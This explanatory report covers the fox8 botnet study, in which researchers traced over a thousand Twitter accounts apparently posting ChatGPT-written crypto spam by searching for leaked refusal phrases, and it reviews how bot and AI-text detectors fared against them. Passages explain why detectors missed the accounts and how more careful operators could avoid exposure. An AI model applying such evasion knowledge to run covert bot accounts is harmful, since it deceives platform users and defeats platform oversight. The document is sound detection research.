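# The fox8 botnet study: a network of Twitter accounts that posted with ChatGPT

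## What was the fox8 botnet, and how was it found?

The fox8 botnet was a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, active in early 2023, that posed as ordinary people and appear to have used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. The accounts posted mostly about cryptocurrency and promoted three dubious websites, including fox8.news, after which the network is named. The accounts had mistakenly tweeted messages in which ChatGPT refused a request, and Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer used these to trace the network in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024).

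Yang and Menczer did the study at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, a research centre that studies manipulation on social platforms. They posted a preprint on 30 July 2023. The Observatory's *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023) followed three days later, with recent tweets from the 1,140 accounts and, for comparison, from 1,140 human ones. The *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* published the paper on 29 May 2024. Its abstract is identical to the preprint's, with the same main findings and the same caveat that the botnet "appears to employ ChatGPT".

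### Social bots and ChatGPT's refusals

A social bot is a social media account run at least partly by software. "Botnet" here means a group of social bots that one operator seems to run together. In computer security, the word usually means a network of hacked machines.

Social bots are much older than ChatGPT. Menczer told Vice, in *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*, that the Indiana lab had developed tools to detect them almost ten years earlier. People running the older bots could either use software to copy one message into a thousand accounts, which made the accounts easy to match, or have people write a thousand different messages, which took time and money. Researchers also disagreed about how many bots there were. One sceptic, quoted by The Decoder in *Is ChatGPT making the social bot dystopia a reality*, held that studies had repeatedly mislabelled ordinary Twitter users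 as bots "en masse". The Decoder's article still treated ChatGPT as a real change, because it was the first widely available program that could write freely worded tweets automatically.

Most claims that an account is a bot rest on its behaviour, such as how often it posts, whom it follows and what it repeats. Sceptics have reason to question these claims, because people behave oddly too. A tweet that begins "as an AI language model" is a different kind of evidence, but the search would show that it is not conclusive on its own.

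ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. Its refusals come from a later stage of training, called fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model to avoid harmful output. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a study of which requests ChatGPT refused, attributes the pattern to individual engineers' choices and company policy at this stage. The researchers gave ChatGPT 1,706 offensive and harmless prompts and sorted the replies by hand into compliance and refusal. They then trained a classifier to predict refusals from the prompt alone, and it was right for 76% of 985 test questions. Someone sending ChatGPT prompts in bulk could not have reliably predicted which ones it would refuse.

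The refusals were also repetitive. When Vice's reporter asked for a dark joke, ChatGPT replied, "As an AI language model, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content". Phrases like this were so common that they became internet jokes. The repetition continued after early 2023. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Fixed wording made refusals searchable, since anyone who knew the stock phrase could search Twitter for it.

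Nobody outside the operation has seen its software, but the program presumably sent ChatGPT an instruction, such as to write a reply to another tweet, and posted whatever text came back. A refusal came back as ordinary text in place of the requested reply. Unless the program checked the text before posting, it tweeted the apology under the fake person's name and photograph. Yang and Menczer point out that a simple keyword filter would catch such messages. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer attributed the lapse to coders who were "a bit sloppy".

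### The search

Yang and Menczer credit two Twitter users, @conspirator0 and @jsrailton, with inspiring their search for the phrase. @conspirator0 is an online researcher known as Conspirador Norteño. In April 2023, according to Vice, Norteño described what looked like a spam network driven by ChatGPT. It included at least 59,645 accounts with few followers and few tweets, which had recently posted the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content". Most of the accounts were created between 2010 and 2016, and some had posted nothing for years, which suggested to Norteño that someone had hijacked or bought them.

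By mid-April, people who followed the subject commonly knew that they could find such bots by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model". Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"* (2023), a blog entry of 17 April, that the search turned up "hundreds of bot accounts". He added that someone could do a good study of what such accounts tweeted about and whom they followed and retweeted, if Twitter still sold access to its search data at an affordable price. Yang and Menczer carried out a study much like the one he described.

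The researchers used Twitter's programming interface to collect tweets posted between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023 that contained the phrase "as an ai language model". ChatGPT was released two months into this period, so nearly all of the relevant tweets must come from the last five months. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76% were probably humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. Vice had earlier searched Twitter for a similar phrase and found many people posting it as a joke. Some openly automated accounts, such as @ReplyGPT, also posted it when they could not do what a user asked. If Yang and Menczer had called every account with the phrase a bot, they would have been wrong in about three out of four cases, and would have made the error that the sceptics complained of.

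Yang and Menczer found a second clue in the links. The accounts that had posted the phrase repeatedly linked to three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Yang and Menczer picked out the accounts that had linked to these sites, checked them by hand, and arrived at 1,140. Justin Hendrix, in *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT* (2023), an early report on the preprint, wrote that the discovery had taken no "fancy forensic tools". The bot detectors of the day would have been of little help, since they rated most of the accounts human.

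The 1,140 fox8 accounts make up one in eight of the 9,112 accounts in the search results. If the hand-checked sample of 100 is representative, about a quarter of the 9,112, or some 2,200 accounts, were not people sharing ChatGPT's output. The fox8 accounts would be about half of these. The other half probably included automated accounts unrelated to fox8, but the estimate of its size is very rough because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

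### What the selection implies

Yang and Menczer compare the fox8 accounts with 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase but did not belong to the botnet. A total of 9,112 accounts had posted it, which leaves 1,140, the number of accounts in the botnet. Every fox8 account therefore appears to have posted the phrase at least once.

The figure of 1,140 is best read as a minimum, because the method counted only accounts that had both accidentally posted a refusal and linked to one of three websites. It would have missed accounts from the same operator that had done only one of these things, accounts whose refusals were all worded differently, and accounts whose owners had deleted the refusal before the search. The link requirement may also have excluded some accounts with short histories, since on average only about 3% of a fox8 account's tweets linked to any of the three sites.

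The true number may have been a good deal higher, but the evidence is too weak to give an estimate. Among the accounts' recent tweets, Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 that were self-revealing, meaning that their text showed a language model had written them. That is little more than one per account. If such tweets were rare accidents that happened at random across the operator's accounts, an average so close to one would suggest that many more accounts had not yet posted one. But the operator could have noticed the first ones and corrected the fault, in which case few accounts would have posted a second, whatever the size of the network.

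The slips also depended on what the operator asked ChatGPT to write. ChatGPT refuses abusive requests far more often than harmless ones, so an account set up only for friendly chatter would have posted few refusals, and the search would probably have missed it.

Norteño's network shows how much the search results depended on the choice of phrase. The network had at least 59,645 accounts, and Yang and Menczer's search returned only 9,112 accounts in total, so it can have caught no more than a small part of the network, if any. The sentence those accounts were posting does not contain the words "as an ai language model". Vice reported that Twitter had suspended several accounts that resembled Norteño's, but it did not connect the suspensions with fox8.

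Wrongly including human accounts seems less of a worry. A person could have met both conditions by sharing a ChatGPT joke and linking to fox8.news in good faith. But the hand check should have removed most such people, and the site was only a few weeks old, so it cannot have had many innocent readers.

### The evidence for ChatGPT and for a single operator

A language model almost certainly wrote the self-revealing tweets. Thousands of people pasted refusals as a joke, but it is not believable that more than a thousand people did so while all promoting the same three obscure websites.

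The evidence for ChatGPT in particular is the refusals that name its maker, OpenAI. The refusal that Menczer gave in Stuff as the most common cites "OpenAI's Content Policy", though the paper describes explicit mentions of OpenAI as occasional. However common they were, these refusals point strongly to an OpenAI model. They don't quite prove it, since a program that someone else had trained on ChatGPT's answers could repeat the same sentences, but ChatGPT is by far the simplest explanation.

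The ordinary tweets carry no such label, and Yang and Menczer state that they cannot guarantee that a language model wrote all of the accounts' content. Some of it could have come from templates, other people's tweets or the operator. Descriptions of the botnet have sometimes been more certain than the evidence supports. In its announcement of 21 August 2023, also titled *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the Observatory on Social Media wrote that the accounts "employ ChatGPT" to post machine-generated content. The journal abstract, published nine months later, kept the more careful "appears to employ", which is the better wording to quote.

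The first body of evidence that one operator ran the network comes from the websites. Two of the domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third on 9 February, all with the owner's identity hidden. All three lead to the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. The sites seem to use the same theme (a ready-made page design) for the website-building program WordPress. None gives any details of an editorial team. All three take their articles from established outlets such as Vox and Forbes, and all showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software.

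The shared IP address and theme would not mean much alone, because hosting companies routinely put many unrelated customers on one address, and thousands of sites may use a popular theme. Registration within two days is stronger evidence, and the pop-ups are stronger still, because they suggest a shared purpose as well as shared equipment. Hendrix seems right that the three sites were "likely all controlled by the same anonymous owner".

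The accounts' behavior suggests that they belong together. They followed one another densely, replied to and retweeted one another, and divided their activity between posting, replying and retweeting in such similar proportions that Yang and Menczer suspect a single program set the pattern for all of them. Unconnected spammers advertising the same three websites would have had little reason to do any of this. Yang and Menczer chose the accounts because they linked to those sites, so it would be circular to treat the links as evidence of a connection. The behavior is better evidence because it played no part in the selection.

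The operator of the accounts remains unknown and may not have been the owner of the websites. Some people sell social media promotion as a service, so the owner of the three new websites could have hired an existing botnet. The hidden registrations and the low share of tweets that linked to the sites are consistent with either arrangement.

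## What did the accounts do, and what was ChatGPT used for?

### Profiles and activity

The average fox8 account had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, though some were created in 2023. Their profile descriptions commonly mentioned cryptocurrencies and blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Many accounts occasionally posted photographs, often selfies. Yang and Menczer found that these came from Instagram and other websites, so the operator apparently stole the pictures and used AI only for text.

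The accounts have few tweets for their age. An account that has posted 150 times in seven years must have gone long stretches without posting, unless someone deleted its older tweets. Most of the accounts also existed long before ChatGPT. The operator may have bought or hijacked dormant accounts, as Norteño suspected of the larger spam network, or may have owned them for years and used them for something else.

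On average, 25.6% of a fox8 account's tweets were original, 36.1% were replies, and 38.4% were retweets or quotes (retweets with a comment added). Yang and Menczer plotted the fox8 accounts and the human accounts in their dataset by these three shares. The fox8 accounts clustered in one region, while the human accounts were spread across the whole plot, since some people mostly reply and others mostly retweet. Yang and Menczer speculate that all the fox8 accounts followed "a single probabilistic model", meaning a program that chooses each account's next action at random, with set odds for posting, replying and retweeting.

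The bunching suggests a shared program, and the figures fit common management well, but they are weak evidence that every account followed the same fixed odds. The standard deviation of each share, a measure of how far accounts typically lie from the average, is more than 21 percentage points. With the same fixed odds, an account with 150 tweets would typically have come within about four points of the average. Accounts with only a handful of tweets would vary more, and some accounts may still have carried tweets from an earlier owner. The operator could also have given different accounts different odds.

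### Links among the accounts

The fox8 accounts had an average of about 14 followers inside the botnet, with a standard deviation of about five. Follower counts vary much more in ordinary social networks, where a few people have a great many followers and most have few. Yang and Menczer therefore concluded that the operator had arranged for the accounts to follow one another. Followers from the botnet made up nearly a fifth of an average account's 74 followers. The real proportion of fake followers may have been higher, because the search probably missed some of the operator's accounts.

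Replies are harder to interpret, since people who share an interest also reply to one another. Yang and Menczer therefore compared the fox8 accounts with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted "as an ai language model". Many of these people had at least discussed AI, so some contact among them was likely. A random sample of Twitter users would probably have contained no replies between members, and almost any group would have looked coordinated beside it. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, about twelve times the 0.016% in the comparison group. Retweets followed a similar pattern, and contact between the two groups was extremely rare.

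The twelvefold gap exaggerates the difference in behaviour because the comparison group was seven times as large, and replying to the same number of accounts covers a smaller share of a larger group. Multiplying each percentage by the size of its group shows that a typical fox8 account had replied to a little over two fellow members, and a typical comparison account to a little over one. The even pattern of following is better evidence that someone coordinated the accounts.

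The average account had posted about 50 replies but had replied to only two or three other fox8 accounts. Unless it replied to those few accounts many times, most of its replies went to users outside the botnet.

### What the accounts promoted

Most of the accounts' ten most-used hashtags were about cryptocurrency or blockchains, and so were most of the outside accounts that they replied to, quoted or retweeted. *Scientists found over 1,000 AI bots on X stealing selfies* (2023), a New York Post article, lists #bitcoin, #crypto and #web3 among the hashtags, and the crypto news accounts @ForbesCrypto and @WatcherGuru among the outside accounts. The fox8 accounts also frequently interacted with @GlobalEconNews, the official account of globaleconomics.news, and filled the lists of accounts that had replied to, retweeted or liked its tweets.

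Only about 3% of an account's tweets linked to fox8.news or the other two sites, which is four or five tweets per account and roughly 5,000 across the network. In many of them, the text did not match the linked article, and some contained a ChatGPT refusal. Yang and Menczer infer that the operator used ChatGPT to write captions for the links and did not check the results.

The purpose of the other 97% is less certain. Some of it may have been meant to disguise the spam, since an account that only posts links to one website is easy to recognise. Some may have been meant to attract an audience. ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots* describes a different crypto network with AI-written tweets. Timothy Graham, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, suspected that network was "just trying to recruit followers" and let its fake accounts age. Most fox8 accounts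 were already old, but they too may have been gathering followers for later use.

Platforms generally use replies and retweets as signs of interest when deciding which posts to recommend, and readers are more likely to take an account for a person when they see it in conversation. Menczer described both effects in a remark quoted in Protos' *X users manipulated by ChatGPT bots to visit malicious crypto sites*: "It tricks both the platform and the users." A reply under a popular crypto account also puts the bot in front of that account's readers. This would explain why the bots interacted with @ForbesCrypto and @WatcherGuru, even if neither had an arrangement with the operator.

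### How much of the text came from ChatGPT

ChatGPT could have written at most about 62% of what the accounts posted, plus a few comments on quoted tweets. That 62% consisted of original tweets and replies. The rest were retweets and quotes (38.4%), and because quotes were rare, nearly all of these posts just repeated other people's words.

A later experiment gives some evidence of how much of this remainder ChatGPT wrote. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Reddit and Telegram messages paired with AI imitations of them, and tested it on the fox8 accounts. Their score is the chance that the detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On single messages, one version of the detector scored 0.96 with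 the team's own data but only 0.72 with the fox8 data. When the team averaged its results over all of an account's tweets, it scored 0.989.

The score on single tweets would be low if the operator had taken many of them from templates or other people, because the test counts every tweet from a fox8 account as machine-written. But the detector had learned from the output of other language models on other platforms, which could also have lowered the score. The high score for whole accounts doesn't show how much ChatGPT wrote either, because an account's average would stand out from a human's even if ChatGPT had written only part of its text.

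### The self-revealing tweets

The best evidence of what the operator asked for comes from the 1,205 tweets whose text gave the language model away. They were roughly 1% of the accounts' recent tweets. Yang and Menczer sorted them by hand into five categories. The percentages here follow from the counts. (For the last category Yang and Menczer print 0.0%, evidently a slip.)

| Category | Tweets | Share | From an example |
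|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 980 | 81.3% | "violates OpenAI's Content Policy on generating harmful or inappropriate content" |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 148 | 12.3% | "I cannot browse Twitter and access specific tweets" |
| Other forbidden content | 49 | 4.1% | "I cannot provide investment advice" |
| Positive content | 23 | 1.9% | "I strive to keep things positive and uplifting" |
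| Other | 5 | 0.4% | "I don't have to pay taxes" |

The 148 tweets about the model's abilities are the best evidence of how the operator used it. They included statements that ChatGPT could not browse Twitter, play a game or assess a link, and sometimes requests for more information. These tweets were often replies, so Yang and Menczer conclude that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations. The example in the table continues with the words "to provide replies". In that case, the program may have sent ChatGPT a link to a tweet, or a request that mentioned the tweet without including its text.

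Some of the tweets in the last two categories were not refusals. In the example about taxes, ChatGPT calls the subject interesting and jokes that an AI has no need to worry about "intergenerational wealth transfer". This is the sort of light comment that the operator presumably wanted, except that it reveals that an AI wrote it. The many successful replies may have been similar but without that mistake.

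Yang and Menczer warn of selection bias. ChatGPT is more likely to refuse harmful requests, so these are overrepresented among the tweets that gave the accounts away and may have made up much less than four-fifths of the operator's requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator sent 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. If ChatGPT refused half of the harmful requests and one in 400 of the others, it would refuse 100 harmful requests and about 25 harmless ones. Harmful requests would then make up 80% of the refusals but only 2% of all requests. Yang and Menczer believe that the operator used a variety of prompts, some of which asked for negative comments.

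### Did the botnet spread harmful comments?

In the journal abstract, Yang and Menczer write that the accounts' ChatGPT-generated content "spreads harmful comments". Their evidence is mainly the 980 refusals, in which the accounts posted an apology from ChatGPT instead of the requested content. Other hostile requests may well have succeeded, since ChatGPT did not refuse consistently and the operator had probably made many more than 980 attempts. But Yang and Menczer do not quote or count any harmful comments that the accounts posted.

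The operator may not have asked for hostile text in all 980 cases. To get a reply to someone's tweet, the program would normally have had to include that tweet in its request. ChatGPT may have refused because the tweet was abusive or obscene, even when the instruction was only to write a friendly answer. Yang and Menczer do not discuss this possibility, but anyone who could recover the tweets that the refusals answered could test it.

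The dataset from the Observatory on Social Media shows what the accounts published. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) used it to test a method that measures which of two opposed word lists an author's language is closer to. They checked how well each pair of lists separated the fox8 accounts from the human ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The best pair, scam and finance terms such as "airdrop" and "seed phrase" against everyday vocabulary, scored 0.96. News language against personal experience scored 0.95, advertising against hedged opinion 0.92, and toxic against civil language 0.87, the lowest. Bento and colleagues conclude that style and subject set the bots apart, rather than general toxicity.

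Their result is some indirect evidence against the idea that the botnet was devoted to abuse. A score of 0.87 still means that the two groups differed considerably in toxic and civil vocabulary, but it doesn't show which group was more toxic, because unusually polite bots would produce it as easily as unusually rude ones. A direct count of hostile tweets would be better evidence. Without one, it is only safe to say that the operator's requests often conflicted with ChatGPT's rules on harmful content.

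### Reach and damage

Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people saw the tweets, clicked on the links, installed the software that the sites offered or lost money. Menczer (2026) later wrote in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, an article for The Conversation that Stuff reprinted, that the bots tricked the recommendation algorithm of X (Twitter's name since July 2023) and gained "significant numbers of followers and influence". The article contains no figures to support this.

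An average of 74 followers is hard to describe as significant for a single account. The total for all 1,140 accounts is more impressive, at about 84,000, or some 69,000 without the followers inside the botnet. But this total counts a person who followed ten of the accounts ten times, and it includes an unknown number of other bots. The accounts may have gained followers after Yang and Menczer collected their data, though Menczer does not claim that they did.

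Follower counts are a poor guide to reach for accounts that reply so much, because anyone who reads a conversation can see the replies. *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), a Clemson University report, describes a different network of AI-run accounts on X that only replied to other people. Those accounts had 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake, yet a typical post received several dozen views. If fox8's replies did about as well, the whole network would have collected a few million views. That would still be weak evidence of influence, since a view can be a glance, and the posts in the Clemson report drew only 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts in total.

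The evidence of financial harm is even weaker. The New York Post reported that people thought the bots had stolen from crypto wallets, but Yang and Menczer's paper does not show that they did. The newspaper also took a sentence about distorting debate on elections and public health, which Yang and Menczer had written about earlier social bots in general, and applied it to fox8. The closest they came to documenting a danger was the pop-ups on the three websites, and they do not report testing the software that the pop-ups offered.

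Someone at X took down the 1,140 accounts soon after the study appeared, according to the New York Post, which cites Wired. Menczer told Wired he had not reported the accounts to the company because "they are not really responsive".

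## Why did detection tools miss the accounts, and would they catch them now?

Detection tools in 2023 missed the fox8 accounts for two main reasons. Bot detectors had been trained on older kinds of bots, and AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, worked badly on texts as short as tweets. Newer detectors can tell the fox8 accounts from the human accounts in the public dataset, fox8-23, almost without error. But the dataset makes this easier than finding similar bots on a live platform.

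### The tests in 2023

Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer, their own research centre's tool for detecting Twitter bots. It uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and social network to score the account from 0 (least like a bot) to 5 (most like a bot). With a threshold of 2.5, its recall (the share of real bots that a tool catches) was almost zero. Botometer's separate scores for particular types of bot also missed the accounts.

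The Observatory trained this version of Botometer before the release of ChatGPT and did not design it to detect bots that use language models. The fox8 accounts also showed few signs of automation. Most were years old, and they mixed original tweets with replies and retweets, as many people do. Yang and Menczer write that even human experts could not easily judge these accounts one at a time.

The next two tools were AI-text detectors designed to recognise ChatGPT's writing. Yang and Menczer left out retweets and anything not in English, and deleted links and the usernames that Twitter adds to replies.

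GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text, and its documentation recommended a threshold of 0.65. It required at least 250 characters, so the researchers joined each account's tweets into one text. The fox8 accounts scored close to zero. Individual sentences also scored close to zero, including those from the self-revealing tweets, which readers could recognise by the words "as an AI language model".

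OpenAI's detector, the AI text classifier, required at least 1,000 characters, so Yang and Menczer joined tweets together to reach the minimum. The classifier scored text from 0 to 100, and its web page called a text "possibly" AI-generated only above 90. Most of the joined texts scored near zero. Yang and Menczer suspected that this was because ChatGPT had not written the joined tweets in a single session. They then scored each tweet separately through the undocumented programming interface behind the web page, which let them avoid the minimum length. The self-revealing tweets now typically scored very high, but the scores of the others ranged across the whole scale.

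OpenAI had warned against this kind of use in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), calling the classifier "very unreliable" on texts below 1,000 characters. In OpenAI's own tests, it labelled only 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written, and it wrongly gave 9% of human-written texts the same label. These errors on human texts are false positives. In bot detection, a false positive is a human account labelled as a bot.

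A single tweet's score was therefore weak evidence, but an average over many tweets could be useful. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 and the human accounts in fox8-23 averaged 48.6. Yang and Menczer tried different thresholds and calculated the F1 score for each. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots), so it is high only if both are high. The best threshold was 52.7, with an F1 of 0.84.

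An F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the accounts in fox8-23 are bots and a tool that called every account a bot would score 0.67. The humans' average scores also varied much more than the bots', with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6. If both sets of averages roughly follow a bell curve, the method flagged about 97% of the bots but also about 34% of the humans. These rates give an F1 that matches the published figure, so they are probably close to the real ones.

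### The field test and the base rate

Yang and Menczer then tried the method on ordinary Twitter accounts. They took a random sample of accounts that had tweeted between 8 and 14 May 2023, and found 1,986 with at least one recent English tweet that was not a retweet. Of these, 815 (41%) scored above 52.7. The researchers checked the profiles, tweets and followers of the 250 highest scorers by hand and looked for signs of coordination. Only a few accounts seemed suspicious, and even for these the researchers could not be sure that a language model had written the tweets.

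Many of the false positives had only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60. Accounts with so few tweets are the most likely to have extreme averages, so the top 250 probably contained unusually many of them. The hand check is therefore weaker evidence about the other 565 flagged accounts, some of which may have been bots. But the random accounts with at least four usable tweets scored about the same as the older human accounts, as one would expect if nearly all of them were run by people.

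The method would have struggled even without the short tweets because of the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are LLM-powered bots. Nobody knew this share, but Yang and Menczer believed that such bots were still rare on Twitter. Suppose that 1% of the 1,986 accounts, or about 20, were LLM-powered bots, and that the method caught all of them. Only about 20 of the 815 flags (2.5%) would then be correct. About three in four flags were correct in fox8-23, by the estimate above, because bots make up half of that dataset.

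On 20 July 2023, ten days before Yang and Menczer posted their preprint, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy".

### Coordination

The fox8 accounts were much easier to recognise as a group than individually. They linked to the same websites, used similar hashtags, and followed and replied to one another. Some detection methods look for such patterns by measuring how similar accounts are, for example in what they link to or when they post, and grouping the similar ones. These methods need no examples of known bots, and it doesn't matter how human each account looks on its own.

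In the abstract of the journal version, Yang and Menczer write that the accounts "can be detected through their coordination patterns". This is plausible, but they described the patterns after identifying the accounts. They do not report testing whether a clustering method could pick out the botnet from a large number of ordinary accounts. That would be harder, since people who follow the same cryptocurrency also share links and hashtags.

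Yang and Menczer also doubted that comparing accounts for similarities would work for other LLM-powered bots. Researchers have to choose which similarities to measure, and their choices vary from study to study. The resulting methods can be very precise in particular cases but fail in others. One that looks for shared links, for example, would suit fox8 but miss a botnet whose accounts promote nothing in common. The two therefore wanted a detector that could judge each account by itself.

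### Detectors in 2026

One way to build such a detector is to train it on better examples of machine-written posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues, who include Menczer, did this with their AI imitations of Reddit and Telegram messages, which they based on 6,326 real users. A language model first wrote a short description of each user from up to ten earlier conversations. A second model then wrote what that person might have posted in a particular discussion, at about the same length as the real message. For half of the imitations, the model also received examples of the person's replies in similar discussions. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can reveal that text is AI-written, unless the person had used them. The team produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

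The researchers measured detectors by AUC (area under the curve), a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On single fox8 tweets, the best of their new detectors scored 0.72, while detectors that other researchers had developed scored between 0.54 and 0.62. On whole accounts, the best new detector scored 0.989, and the other researchers' detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.86.

Whole accounts are easier to classify than single tweets because averaging the scores partly cancels the errors. If a bot's tweets score slightly higher overall, that difference remains in the average, while the random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tweets. With 20 tweets, the variation is about 4.5 times smaller than for a single tweet. If each tweet were independent evidence and the scores followed a bell curve, 20 tweets would raise an AUC of 0.72 to about 0.995. Trokhymovych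 and colleagues measured about 0.97, which is lower, as expected, because tweets from one account resemble each other. Someone who always writes stiffly, for example, will keep getting high scores, and averaging cannot remove that error.

Averaging makes any consistent difference between the two groups easier to detect, whatever its cause. The fox8 accounts tweeted mostly about cryptocurrency, and Bento and colleagues could tell most of them from the humans by vocabulary alone. A detector could therefore do well on fox8-23 without recognising machine-written text. This objection applies less to Trokhymovych and colleagues' detector than to most. Each imitation in its training data belonged to the same discussion as the real message, so the topic could not be used to tell them apart. The English messages also came from finance and politics forums, so the training data included many human-written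 messages about money.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the detector in *TRACE-Bot* on fox8-23 itself. They used 60% of the accounts for training, 20% for adjusting the detector and 20% for the final test. The detector combined an account's profile, the order in which the account posted, replied and retweeted, and the scores that two AI-text detectors gave its tweets. It classified 98.46% of the test accounts correctly.

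Profile data alone gave the same accuracy. The order of activity alone gave 88.2%. The tweet scores alone, which came from the part of the system that looked for AI-written text, gave 82.2%, the lowest of the three. Wang and colleagues also trained older types of detector on fox8-23, and the best reached 98.0%, so the training data seem to have mattered more than the detector's design.

Another experiment supports this. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trained detectors on other bot datasets and then tested them on the fox8 data. Four standard methods that used only profile data had F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, of 0.23 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Profiles were thus misleading for detectors trained only on other bots, even though they were almost perfect evidence for detectors trained on fox8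 accounts. Botometer was also trained on older bots, so profiles were misleading for it too.

The new method in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) did far better, with 96.4% accuracy. It uses a language model to summarise each account's posts and trains the detector to rely less on clues about which dataset an account came from. This is the best evidence that a detector can find the fox8 accounts without training on them. But three of the four datasets that supplied fox8-23's human accounts are also among the paper's other datasets, so the detector may have trained on some of the same people. The result is also hard to compare with the others because the test must have contained unequal numbers of bots and humans; some of the accuracy and F1 figures could not otherwise occur together.

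### What makes fox8-23 easy

The two halves of fox8-23 come from different times and sources. Yang and Menczer collected the bots' tweets in 2023. For the humans, they took 285 accounts from each of four older datasets, whose tweets researchers had collected years before ChatGPT. This was a sensible way to make sure that people had written those tweets, but it also means that a detector can succeed by recognising old data. For example, one fox8 profile that Wang and colleagues analyse mentions Web3, a word for blockchain-based online services. Few people used the word before 2021, so hardly any of the older profiles could have contained it.

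One of the four older datasets consists of accounts that used hashtags about the 2018 US elections, so part of the task is to distinguish people interested in politics from bots that promote cryptocurrency.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed how much such details can matter. In one widely used bot dataset, separate from fox8-23, every human account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because researchers had originally collected the accounts to study natural disasters. Checking for that word alone correctly classified 98% of the accounts. On the 2018 election dataset, a single yes-or-no question correctly classified 97%. When Hays and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, most did no better than guessing. Their study predates fox8-23, but fox8-23 has the same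 weakness, since all its bots come from one source and all its humans from others.

All 1,140 bots in fox8-23 appear to belong to one operator, so the bots in *TRACE-Bot*'s final test closely resembled those in its training data. The result shows that the detector can find more fox8 accounts after seeing several hundred of them, but it is much weaker evidence that it could find another operator's bots.

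The self-revealing tweets probably had little effect on the detectors' results, even though they show which accounts used ChatGPT. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Trokhymovych and colleagues report removing them, but they make up only about 0.8% of the fox8 accounts' tweets in the dataset. A random sample of 20 tweets would usually contain none, yet 20 tweets were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. The tweets could have affected *TRACE-Bot* more, because it used each account's highest tweet score, which a single refusal could raise. However, its accuracy fell only to 98.0% when Wang and colleagues left out the tweet scores.

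Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the dataset's bots date from before AI-written text reached its current quality. Their own results support this concern, because messages from the larger of their two language models were harder to detect, as were messages written with examples of the person's earlier replies. They also warn that the bots had openly revealed themselves and were "relatively easy to spot". Although the refusals do not make an account's other tweets easier to recognise, an operator who failed to filter them out may well have been careless in other ways, for example by giving many accounts similar profiles.

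The equal numbers of bots and humans also make the results look better than they should, as they did in 2023. *TRACE-Bot*'s published figures correspond to seven errors among 456 test accounts, with three bots missed and four of the 228 humans wrongly flagged. At the same error rates, in a group of 2,000 accounts of which 1% were bots, the detector would catch nearly all 20 bots but wrongly flag about 35 people, so little more than a third of its flags would be right. That is far better than 2.5%, but it would hold only if the detector worked as well on unfamiliar bots and present-day users as it did on fox8-23.

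## What does the case show about influence operations that use language models?

The fox8 accounts promoted websites, and Yang and Menczer did not find that the accounts took part in a political campaign. The accounts' closest connection to politics was in the 49 refusals of "other forbidden content", some of which were responses to requests for political opinions. Those requests may have arisen only because a bot was replying to someone else's political tweet.

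Influence operations are organised and usually covert attempts to change what a public believes or does. They could use the same software as the fox8 botnet, because a program that has ChatGPT reply to tweets about Bitcoin can also have it reply to tweets about a political candidate. Evidence that people have done this, and that it works, has to come from later cases.

### The tip of the iceberg

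Yang and Menczer wrote that fox8 was "likely the tip of the iceberg", since the operators of other bots "may not be as careless". Their search could find only operators whose software posted ChatGPT's refusals without anyone checking them. Menczer repeated the argument in Stuff in 2026, adding that better coders could also use open-source models without ethical guardrails.

The inference is sound, but it doesn't establish how many botnets remain hidden. If half of all such operators were careless enough to show up in the search, one known botnet would suggest about one hidden one, but if only one in a hundred were that careless, it would suggest about 99. The search results are consistent with either figure, and also with no careful operator having tried yet, because the method yields no evidence about operators who make no mistakes.

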